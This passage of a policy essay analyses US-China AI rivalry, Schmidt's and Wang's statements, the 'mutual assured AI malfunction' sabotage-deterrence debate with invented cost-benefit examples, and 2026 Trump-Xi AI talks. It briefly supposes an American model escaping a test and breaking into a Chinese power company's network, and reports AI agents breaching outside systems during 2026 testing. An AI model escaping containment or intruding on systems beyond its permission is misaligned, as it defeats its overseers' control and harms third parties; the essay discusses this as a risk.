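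Schmidt's estimates of China's position have changed a good deal. In May 2024 he put the United States two to three years ahead (IBTimes UK, *Former Google CEO Says US Is 'Two or Three Years Ahead'*). In December 2025 he thought China might fall behind for lack of capital (Chang, *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*). In May 2026 he told an AI exposition in Washington that the latest analysis put China within six months, which he called "a nanosecond" in his world. The transcript is from a newsletter post hostile to him, Meaning in History's *AI Could Be Dangerous, So It's Best To Give Total Control*. The recording seems genuine, since the Chinese technology site IT之家 checked a clip of the remarks and traced it to the event (*谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源*, 2026).

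He repeated the six-month figure in October 2026 on a podcast with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. This time he added that the United States was already losing because Chinese companies were giving their models away, according to *Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. His estimates are easier to reconcile if he was measuring different things, since a country can be short of capital, close behind in model quality and ahead on price at the same time.

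Schmidt's autumn statements on self-improving AI are less well documented. According to Hohmann, in the newsletter *Why are tech oligarchs silently prepping for ‘AI apocalypse’?*, he said in an interview with the investment company Blackstone that AI systems were learning to improve themselves, that Silicon Valley insiders thought superintelligence could arrive within two years, and that the answer included more government oversight. Hohmann plainly distrusts him. On 29 November, Mark (2026), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, reported him as saying that recursive self-improvement was already happening, faster than he could follow, but the post is little more than a headline with links to two clips. Both reports fit his earlier statements, but they give too little detail to show what sort of oversight he now wants, or that he has changed his mind about a state project.

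### Can he back a contest and oppose a race?

Schmidt wants the United States to beat China in chips, drones, robots and everyday software, and he helped restrict China's supply of advanced chips. He also warns that a race for dominance could end in disaster, which can seem inconsistent with wanting to beat China.

In his defence, two countries can compete hard without either trying to make the other helpless. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for decades, and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty during that time. Hendrycks and colleagues want superpowers to compete in making chips and drones instead of each trying to be the only state with capable AI. Much of what Schmidt has said about China since 2025 is about this kind of competition. If developing countries choose cheap Chinese models over American ones, American companies lose customers and Washington loses influence,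 but neither government has to fear for its survival.

However, China may not be able to see the difference. Schmidt told the Washington audience that he had been "strongly in favor" of limiting China's access to chips. Hendrycks and colleagues justify chip controls mainly as a way to keep chips from terrorists and pariah states, but their own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that sends chips on to China. They also argue that AI capabilities depend mainly on compute. If so, chip controls should hold China back in AI generally, and they warn that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A successful policy of competition could therefore provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, even without a Manhattan Project.

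Their best reply is that inspections could reassure each side about what the other was building. They suggest that AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site was creating a forbidden kind of model, which would protect commercial and military secrets. But they call this idea speculative, and without something like it each government has to guess what its rival is building.

So Schmidt's aims are consistent but hard to achieve. A lead large enough to reassure Washington might also alarm Beijing. His rhetoric probably doesn't help. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he was warning audiences about a hypothetical contest in which a fast-moving rival was only about six months behind the United States. Within a year he was saying much the same about the real China. An official who heard that the lead was nearly gone, and then that the United States was already losing,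 could easily conclude that it needed a crash programme.

### What the authors have at stake

Schmidt has a large financial interest in how governments treat AI companies. Bloomberg reported on 19 October 2026 that he owned about 1 per cent of Anthropic, according to CNA's *Former Google CEO Schmidt owns 1% stake in Anthropic, Bloomberg reports*. The full story, which The Straits Times reprinted as *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt’s 1% Anthropic stake*, relies on unnamed sources. They said he had put tens of millions of dollars into the company's first large funding round in 2021, when it was worth $461 million. At its latest private valuation of $965 billion, the stake would add nearly $10 billion to his $57.5 billion fortune, though it was unclear whether he had sold any of it. He has also invested in Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs. IBTimes UK had already named him as an Anthropic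 investor in 2024.

A state monopoly could ruin that investment by taking over Anthropic or seizing its chips, so Schmidt has a motive to oppose one. Restrictions on cheap Chinese competitors would probably make his stake more valuable. But the commission's plan could have brought Anthropic very large government contracts, and the testing and liability rules in *Superintelligence Strategy* would cost it money. His interests are mixed, and they don't affect whether China would sabotage an American project. They are a better reason for caution about his business judgements, such as his claim on Tangen's podcast that Anthropic's rapid growth shows there is no AI bubble.

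Wang's position has changed more than Schmidt's. He is now Meta's chief AI officer and leads its superintelligence laboratory, so he runs one of the corporate projects that he and his co-authors compared to the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) describes a warning he published on X in November 2026. An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Wang argued that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than such a proof, so models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of it.

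Mathematicians were still checking the proof, and Wang himself listed experimentation among the things models still lacked, a serious gap in a field that advances largely by experiment. He nonetheless doubted that people could keep control of AI that was free to improve itself without limit. He called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely, and said nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

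Wang wrote that the entire industry would have to leave its default path to avoid that outcome. Twenty months earlier, he, Schmidt and Hendrycks had argued that voluntary pauses by the industry could not end the race, because governments see AI as a means to military dominance. If that argument was right, Meta and its competitors cannot change course by agreeing among themselves, and the US and Chinese governments would both have to want the change.

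## Would rivals sabotage a national AGI project?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that the United States and China would each sabotage the other's bid for superintelligence. It is partly a forecast of how frightened governments would behave and partly a policy, because Schmidt and his co-authors want the two countries to make clearer threats and more limited attacks than they otherwise would. Some critics think sabotage would be too weak to stop a determined government, and others think preparing for it could start a war. Both could be right, because even a failed attack could provoke retaliation.

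### How the threat would work

To sabotage a national AGI project, a rival first has to notice it. Satellites can find the data centres, but only spies or hackers can learn what is running inside. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they think security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to find out.

To sabotage the project, a rival would also have to fear that it will bring dominance or a loss of control. If only one country had superhuman AI scientists, it might develop new weapons faster than others could respond. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, summarises the fear of dominance as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. He and another critic, Oscar Delaney, question whether either country could get that far ahead, since the two are probably only months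 apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could become decisive if the leader automated AI research.

A frightened rival would probably spy on the project first, then covertly interfere with training, then launch open cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack data centres or their power supply. The most extreme step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder methods are enough.

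If all this is predictable, a government considering the project can predict it too. It would be spending a fortune on something it probably could not finish, and making its rival more hostile in the process. Deterrence could therefore work without an attack, because the government might decide not to start, or agree to limits if its rival accepted them as well.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter recursive self-improvement, which they define as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which people use AI tools. They say that a threat tied to a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations. Reaching AGI would therefore not itself trigger an attack. In principle, a government laboratory could build an AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work and stop there without giving anyone a reason to attack, but rivals would have to believe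 that it was going to stop.

### When sabotage pays

A simple condition captures the rival's decision. It gains from sabotage when

e × q × L > C

where e is the chance that sabotage works, q is the chance that the project would bring dominance if left alone, L is what the rival would lose if that happened, and C is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Multiplying e by q gives the chance that the attack prevents a dominance that would otherwise have come about.

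In this invented example, China expects to lose 1,000 units if America becomes dominant and 150 units if it attacks the American project. It thinks the project has a 50 per cent chance of bringing dominance and that sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of stopping it. The expected benefit of attacking is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 300 units, twice the expected loss from attacking. The other two rows of the table change one number each.

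| Invented case | e | q | e × q × L | C | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.5 | 300 | 150 | Yes |
| Better-protected project | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 150 | No |
| Less promising project | 0.6 | 0.2 | 120 | 150 | No |

Deterrence fails against the better-protected project. The project is as dangerous to China as before, but an attack is no longer worthwhile, and if Washington knows this it can ignore the threat. China also holds back from attacking the less promising project, but it has much less reason to deter that one. China attacks once it puts the chance of dominance above 25 per cent if e is 0.6, or above 75 per cent if e is 0.2. If e is below 0.15, it never attacks, even when it is certain of losing.

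James Fearon would put q very low. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to destroy or block almost every warhead at the first attempt, using a method it had never tested. The rival could also use decoys and keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, even a huge lead in AI would not let the United States safely invade China, so China would have much less reason to risk a war over an American project.

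But the rival acts on its own estimates of these numbers, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, writes in the same collection that the fear that an enemy is about to gain a disarming first strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. He describes three ways for a country to avert attacks on its AI projects, and each changes a different part of the condition. It can protect the project, which lowers e. It can threaten retaliation, which raises C, though less so for covert attacks that it cannot trace. It can also offer reassurance, such as openness about its work or a share in the technology, which lowers the rival's estimate of q or L.

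### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But under MAIM a state threatens to attack before its rival has built the weapon, rather than to retaliate after the weapon is used.

A nuclear power with submarines at sea can afford to wait through an ambiguous warning, because it will still be able to retaliate if the attack is real. A government that suspects a rival is close to superintelligence may lose its only chance to act by waiting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND therefore says that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) "inverts" the logic of mutual assured destruction (MAD). In his account, deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could get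 away with striking first, while MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy.

MAIM also threatens a much smaller penalty than MAD did. At least on the lower steps of the escalation ladder, a country mostly risks losing a project rather than being annihilated.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences but say that critics are applying the wrong test. They argue that because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, the fear of sabotage deters states whether or not a victim can prove who attacked it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also ask less of it than people ask of MAD, since MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something more verifiable. Their argument answers the objection about attribution but not Mazarr's main point. Iran is also a weak comparison because, as noted earlier, it had no nuclear weapons with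 which to respond.

### Could a rival see it in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that a rival would often misjudge what it saw. Chips, data centres and total compute are the easiest things to watch, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. The Chinese company had built it with much less money and hardware than comparable American models required.

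Arnold worries that a rival could either overestimate or underestimate a project. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might not notice a new model design until too late. In the invented example, an attack is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds 150 units. If the true chance of dominance is 5 per cent but the stockpile makes it look like 40 per cent, an attack seems to be worth 240 units when it is really worth 30. If the true chance is 50 per cent but looks like 10 per cent, an attack seems to be worth only 60 units when it is really worth 300, so the rival does not act. Better spying would reduce these errors, but an agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the target has good reason to treat the spying as hostile.

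Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks in any case. But a mistaken intelligence estimate does more harm when a government has announced that it will attack on the basis of such estimates than when it has only prepared to.

Even a rival with good intelligence would need to know what it was looking for. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that gives its author's own views, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. It must be impossible to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to see when someone crosses it, and both sides must understand where it is. Recursive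 self-improvement does badly on all three. Each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more, so a country could approach full automation of AI research in small steps, none of which seemed to justify a war. A model built to be good at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its makers intended that.

In November 2026, for example, Schmidt himself reportedly said that recursive self-improvement was already happening. If he meant fully autonomous self-improvement, someone has crossed the line that Hendrycks and Khoja say would clearly justify disruption, but he may have meant only that AI now does a lot of the work under human direction, which would not cross it. A Chinese intelligence officer could not tell from the remark which he meant, and perhaps some American officials could not either.

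Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a similar example. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet near NATO territory must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful. Both are fair examples of vague threats that work, but they involve acts that are easy to see. Radar can follow a jet, and a country knows when its power grid has failed, but automated research happens inside a computer and looks from outside much like any other heavy use of chips.

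Inspections could help, and Schmidt and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. The state could avoid this by threatening something easier to identify, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, but the other side would see that as blackmail. The essay argues instead for moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute, either of which outsiders could monitor more easily. This would delay many of the benefits of AI along with the dangers.

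Recursive self-improvement also gives rivals less time to notice what a project is doing. If it made progress ten times faster, as in the earlier example, the project would make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in the three months a rival might spend confirming an intelligence report. The MIRI essay notes that some people think the whole process could go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years. Their answer depends on those projections, and nobody has yet observed the whole process.

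MAIM is most plausible if AI improves slowly enough for rivals to detect the change but fast enough to frighten them. Delaney notes that if AI improves too quickly, China will be caught unprepared, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

### Stopping a project or slowing it down

RAND first responded in March 2025 with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr recounts that he and his co-authors did not find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Milder attacks might not achieve much, because developers save copies of a model during training and can usually go back to the last good one. According to the MIRI essay, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian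 centrifuges it could have reached.

That essay also describes the threat failing in tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in the roles of governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects carried on more slowly. In the games the author had seen, spying, cyberattacks and even physical strikes never halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and players don't face real attacks, but the result makes sense given the costs of different attacks.

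The invented project described earlier has a 50 per cent chance of bringing dominance. A covert cyberattack might have only a 10 per cent chance of stopping it, which makes the attack worth 50 units to China. The expected loss to China might be just 20 units, because Washington might never prove who did it, so China goes ahead. A missile strike has a 60 per cent chance of success and is worth 300 units, but it could start a nuclear war, so China puts its expected loss at 700 units and holds back. On these numbers, the United States should expect constant harassment but not a decisive attack.

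Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic that sabotage would work, at least for now. Frontier compute is concentrated in a few very large sites, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A government could spread training over many sites or put it in protected buildings, but Delaney observes that this would take time and money and might let China catch up without attacking. China might also claim to have tampered with an American model, and even a false claim could make the US armed forces afraid to rely on that model.

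A rival may also succeed by only delaying the project. In May 2026 Schmidt put China within six months of the United States. If he was right, a six-month interruption would wipe out the American lead. But China would then be level or ahead, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage Chinese projects. Both countries might eventually slow down, as supporters of MAIM hope, or the sabotage might continue.

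Threatening to destroy a government's project may also be a weak deterrent. Rehman and colleagues argue that a government which gives up voluntarily loses the project anyway, so it may as well try. In the starting case of the example, an American project that carries on under threat of attack still has a 20 per cent chance of bringing dominance (a 40 per cent chance of surviving sabotage, times a 50 per cent chance of success if it does), while a project that never starts has none. To deter the government, the attacker would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. The MIRI essay warns that this would mean moving from deterrence by denial (threatening to make an action fail), which tends to be fairly stable, to deterrence by punishment (threatening to make the other side suffer for it), which carries a greater risk of escalation.

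Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state under pressure would have to spend heavily on defending its data centres, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions if it pressed on. They still believe that in practice no state would press on. This is a sensible defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is a much weaker claim than the original claim that no power would dare to attempt a monopoly.

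### Striking early

Rivals have an especially strong incentive to attack a project that might soon become impossible to sabotage. Suppose China puts the chance of dominance at 30 per cent, but in a year will judge the project either harmless or 60 per cent likely to succeed, with equal probability. The other numbers are as in the starting case. Attacking now is worth 180 units and costs 150, for a gain of 30. Waiting is better if the project will still be vulnerable, because China has an even chance of learning that it need not attack. If it instead learns that the project is 60 per cent likely to succeed, it can attack then for a gain of 210, so the expected gain from waiting is 105.

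If the Americans are moving the project into protected sites, sabotage next year would have only a 20 per cent chance of success. An attack then would be worth at most 120 units to China, less than the 150 it would lose by attacking. Waiting therefore gains China nothing, and it does better to attack today. Building the new defences would make an attack more likely until they were finished, even though they would make the project safer afterwards.

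The AI Frontiers essay describes how such reasoning can feed on itself, since each government has a reason to strike first if it thinks the other is about to. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable.

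Hendrycks and Khoja want both countries to leave their AI projects exposed for this reason, while the RAND critics want them better protected. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each promise not to attack the other's AI development, while dispersing, hiding and hardening their own systems so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also look to a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict, using the superpowers' nuclear rivalry as their model.

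The nuclear model supports hardening a project against attack only up to a point. A missile submarine that survives an attack lets its owner retaliate, which discourages the attack without giving the owner control of the world, whereas a superintelligence project that survives continues towards superintelligence. Hardening is therefore reassuring only if superintelligence would not bring sudden dominance. Mazarr argues that it wouldn't. He expects it to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a scientific discovery and its use in factories or weapons. If so, no single project is worth a war, and better defences do little harm. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that automated research could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one, better defences could provoke rivals to attack.

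The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase better describes a bid for total dominance, which they think other countries could reasonably regard as an act of war. They concede that few people see it that way yet, but expect opinion to change as officials grasp the danger. Even so, a country whose data centres had just been attacked would be unlikely to accept that it was the aggressor.

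Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an exclusive American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as a brake. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they also imply, though he does not say so, about a 17 per cent chance that China's sabotage causes such a delay and the United States refuses to back down.

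### Companies as targets

The condition for sabotage does not depend on who owns the project, and a private laboratory could alarm China for much the same reasons as a state one. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most frontier AI companies plan to fully automate their research. A company would need Washington's help to turn its model into military dominance, which lowers q somewhat, but China could hardly count on Washington to refuse.

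Ownership affects how easy sabotage would be. A company is probably less well guarded than a secret state facility. But sabotaging one company would not stop its competitors, and Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States. If the government merged them into a single project, China would have one well-defended target instead of many weaker ones, and less doubt about its purpose.

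Private development does make deterrence harder, because a threat is less likely to reach someone who can weigh the danger and call the project off. A chief executive may be thinking mostly about competitors and may assume that defending the country is the government's job. Officials may be reluctant to intervene because, as the MIRI essay suggests, they fear that any interference could spoil their country's chance of winning. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but admits that companies now make many of the important choices. He expects the government to get more involved once sabotage begins.

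A government that could be attacked over a company's training run needs the power to stop that run before any attack. This is an argument for the sort of blocking power that Amodei proposed, which does not require a state-led AGI project. Without such a power, a president who received a warning from Beijing might be able to do little more than pass it on to the company.

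## Is China pursuing AGI, and could the two governments agree on limits?

Many people who want an American AGI project want it because they think China has one, or soon will. In June 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). The commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project had also assumed, without giving evidence, that China was racing to AGI.

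Judging by the public record, the Chinese government wants AI in as many factories, hospitals and offices as possible, and a chip industry that doesn't depend on the United States. It leaves the pursuit of AGI mostly to companies, though it could take them over.

### What China's plans ask for

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are more concrete and mostly about using AI. They call for adoption of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, which China could achieve with models well short of AGI. A state-backed AI investment fund that began in January 2025 was fairly modest, at about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

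Chinese leaders sometimes mention AGI, or seem to. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which would include any good chatbot. An American official reading a translation could easily mistake a statement about chatbots for evidence that China is racing to build AGI.

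Chinese companies are less ambiguous about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. So China is pursuing AGI in roughly the same sense as the United States, in that several private companies are trying to build it. Schmidt's remark that China was "not pursuing crazy AGI strategies" describes the government's plans better than DeepSeek's.

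Beijing also uses its AI diplomacy to spread the technology. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Such partnerships can win China customers and influence even if nobody ever builds AGI.

### How much the Chinese state controls

The Chinese government has more power over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones, and it doesn't need to own them. Since August 2023, it has required most companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2017 law requires every organisation and citizen to assist the state's intelligence work. A company would have little hope of refusing a demand for its model weights.

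This is still some way from a state-directed project. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang also founded and that paid for DeepSeek's early models. DeepSeek has published the weights of its best-known models, so the Chinese government, like anyone else, already has access to them. Taking over the company would give the government its researchers and their unreleased work.

China might also have a secret project, and the best clue would be the compute it needed. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. A government would be foolish to run its most secret programme on rented machines abroad, because the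 owner might notice and Washington might get the service cut off. Smuggled chips would suit a secret programme much better, but they are a small share of the total.

Chinese chip purchases are another clue. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, while they tried to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government in a desperate hurry to reach AGI would presumably want every good chip it could get, so the small orders suggest that Beijing cares more about independence from American suppliers than about speed. A less comforting explanation is that Chinese companies didn't need H200s because they could rent better chips abroad, which the US Commerce Department only moved to restrict on 16 November.

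None of this rules out a secret Chinese project, since it is only inferred from purchasing patterns. The claim that China has such a project is usually also inferred, from what an ambitious government would be expected to do. Washington would need much better intelligence than either before spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a response.

### What a lead of months is worth

Estimates of how far China trails the United States depend heavily on what people measure, so estimates that seem to conflict could all be right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, close to Schmidt's figure of six. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind", but he was referring to chips.

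Researchers estimate a lag such as Epoch's by noting when an American model reaches a given test score and counting the months until a Chinese model matches it. This can overstate how close China is, because American companies may use a stronger model internally before they release it. Distillation can also make Chinese models look closer than they are, because a model trained on another's answers may imitate it well on familiar tests but do much worse on a long, unfamiliar job, such as breaking into a well-defended network. But Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would make the true gap smaller than the scores suggest.

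The gap in chips would still matter if a Chinese spy copied the weights of the best American model. The two countries would then have equally good models, but if the United States had five times as many chips, it could run five times as many copies. During recursive self-improvement, that would mean five times as many AIs doing research. Progress probably wouldn't be five times faster, since the AIs would interfere with each other's work and run short of chips for experiments.

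The American advantage most likely to last is in hardware. It comes from Nvidia, its suppliers and the export controls, none of which depends on a government laboratory.

A six-month lead in models is a weak basis for a national project. The government could lose that lead through one successful theft, or while it was still moving researchers to a secure site. Supporters can answer, as Hendrycks and Khoja do in a different context, that automated research might turn a few months into a decisive advantage. If so, the same applies to China, and a small American lead in ordinary AI research would not guarantee that the United States automated that research first.

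### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Soon afterwards, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September during economic and trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although officials from both countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

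On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the announcement did not mean that the two countries were negotiating over AI far more capable than people.

The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to ABC News, they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

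Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about how much the two countries' interests differed.

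The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", though he had been reluctant to accept guardrails in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

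Chinese accounts are even vaguer. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, on AI, the official Chinese summary contained only a pledge of greater cooperation.

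The November meeting produced only a principle and a promise of more talks. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, which makes it much harder to check. Outsiders cannot tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what the software recommended. A government would also have a strong reason to stop consulting its officers if it expected to lose a battle because they were slower than the enemy's machines.

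The incident channel is more immediately useful. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might well take it for the start of a sabotage campaign, and a prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation. Such an incident is plausible, since AI agents breached outside systems during testing in 2026. Beijing could check much of Washington's account against the power company's records. But the caller would have to admit that an American developer had lost control of a model, and reveal some of what the model could do. An official might prefer to keep quiet if the Chinese seemed not to have noticed.

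Neither agreement limits how capable an AI model can be. The rivalry over chips also continued. The new American restrictions took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and China's commerce ministry complained that they violated the leaders' understandings. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

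### Slowing down together, or building together

The United States could lose its lead if only American companies observed the wait Amodei proposed between one model and the next. Two waits of 90 days would last about as long as the lead Schmidt described. That is a worst case, because people could keep doing research with older models during the waits. Still, the risk explains why a government that fears China would want Chinese companies to wait too.

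A shared waiting period would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to know what a company was using its newest model for, which they could not tell from outside. They could ask for records, but the company would keep those itself. Both countries would also be strongly tempted to cheat, especially the one that was behind, since a few months of hidden progress might put it ahead.

Governments could also remove the race by building AGI together. One proposal described earlier would have the United States and its allies share decisions over a single training cluster. That might reassure the allies, but China would still face a rival project, which would be better funded.

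If China joined a joint AGI project, neither country would have to fear that the other would own the result. But both would learn everything the project discovered, and either could apply it at home with more chips than it had contributed. Members would therefore have to verify that nobody was running a larger project in secret. That would require almost the same inspections as an agreement not to build AGI, and the joint project would also require a great deal of trust.

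### An agreed halt

Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They propose then using it to halt frontier AI development until researchers have good reason to believe that work can resume without a catastrophe, which might take decades. They argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the switch, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

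They compare the halt with three alternatives and rate how much of each major risk would remain. "Lock-in" here means a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
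| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who already favoured a halt. Their low rating for the risk of war is the most questionable, because it assumes that the agreement holds. A government that suspected its rival of breaching a treaty by building superintelligence would have at least as much reason to attack as it would without the treaty. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to implement and would delay the benefits of AI.

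*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a narrower prohibition. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He would ban systems that combine all three and allow those with only one or two. A model could be superhuman at designing drugs, for instance, if it could do little else and people directed it. He would enforce the ban mainly with hard caps on the compute used to train or run a model. Without the cap on running models, a developer could stay within the training limit and still set thousands of copies to work on AI research.

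A deal like this might suit Beijing better than Washington. The AI Plus targets are about putting AI to use, and Aguirre's cap would not affect most of that. The United States would give up more, because a limit on compute would cancel much of its advantage in chips. But China would have to accept inspectors, and either country would be tempted to cheat so that it alone was still building AGI.

### Could anyone enforce it?

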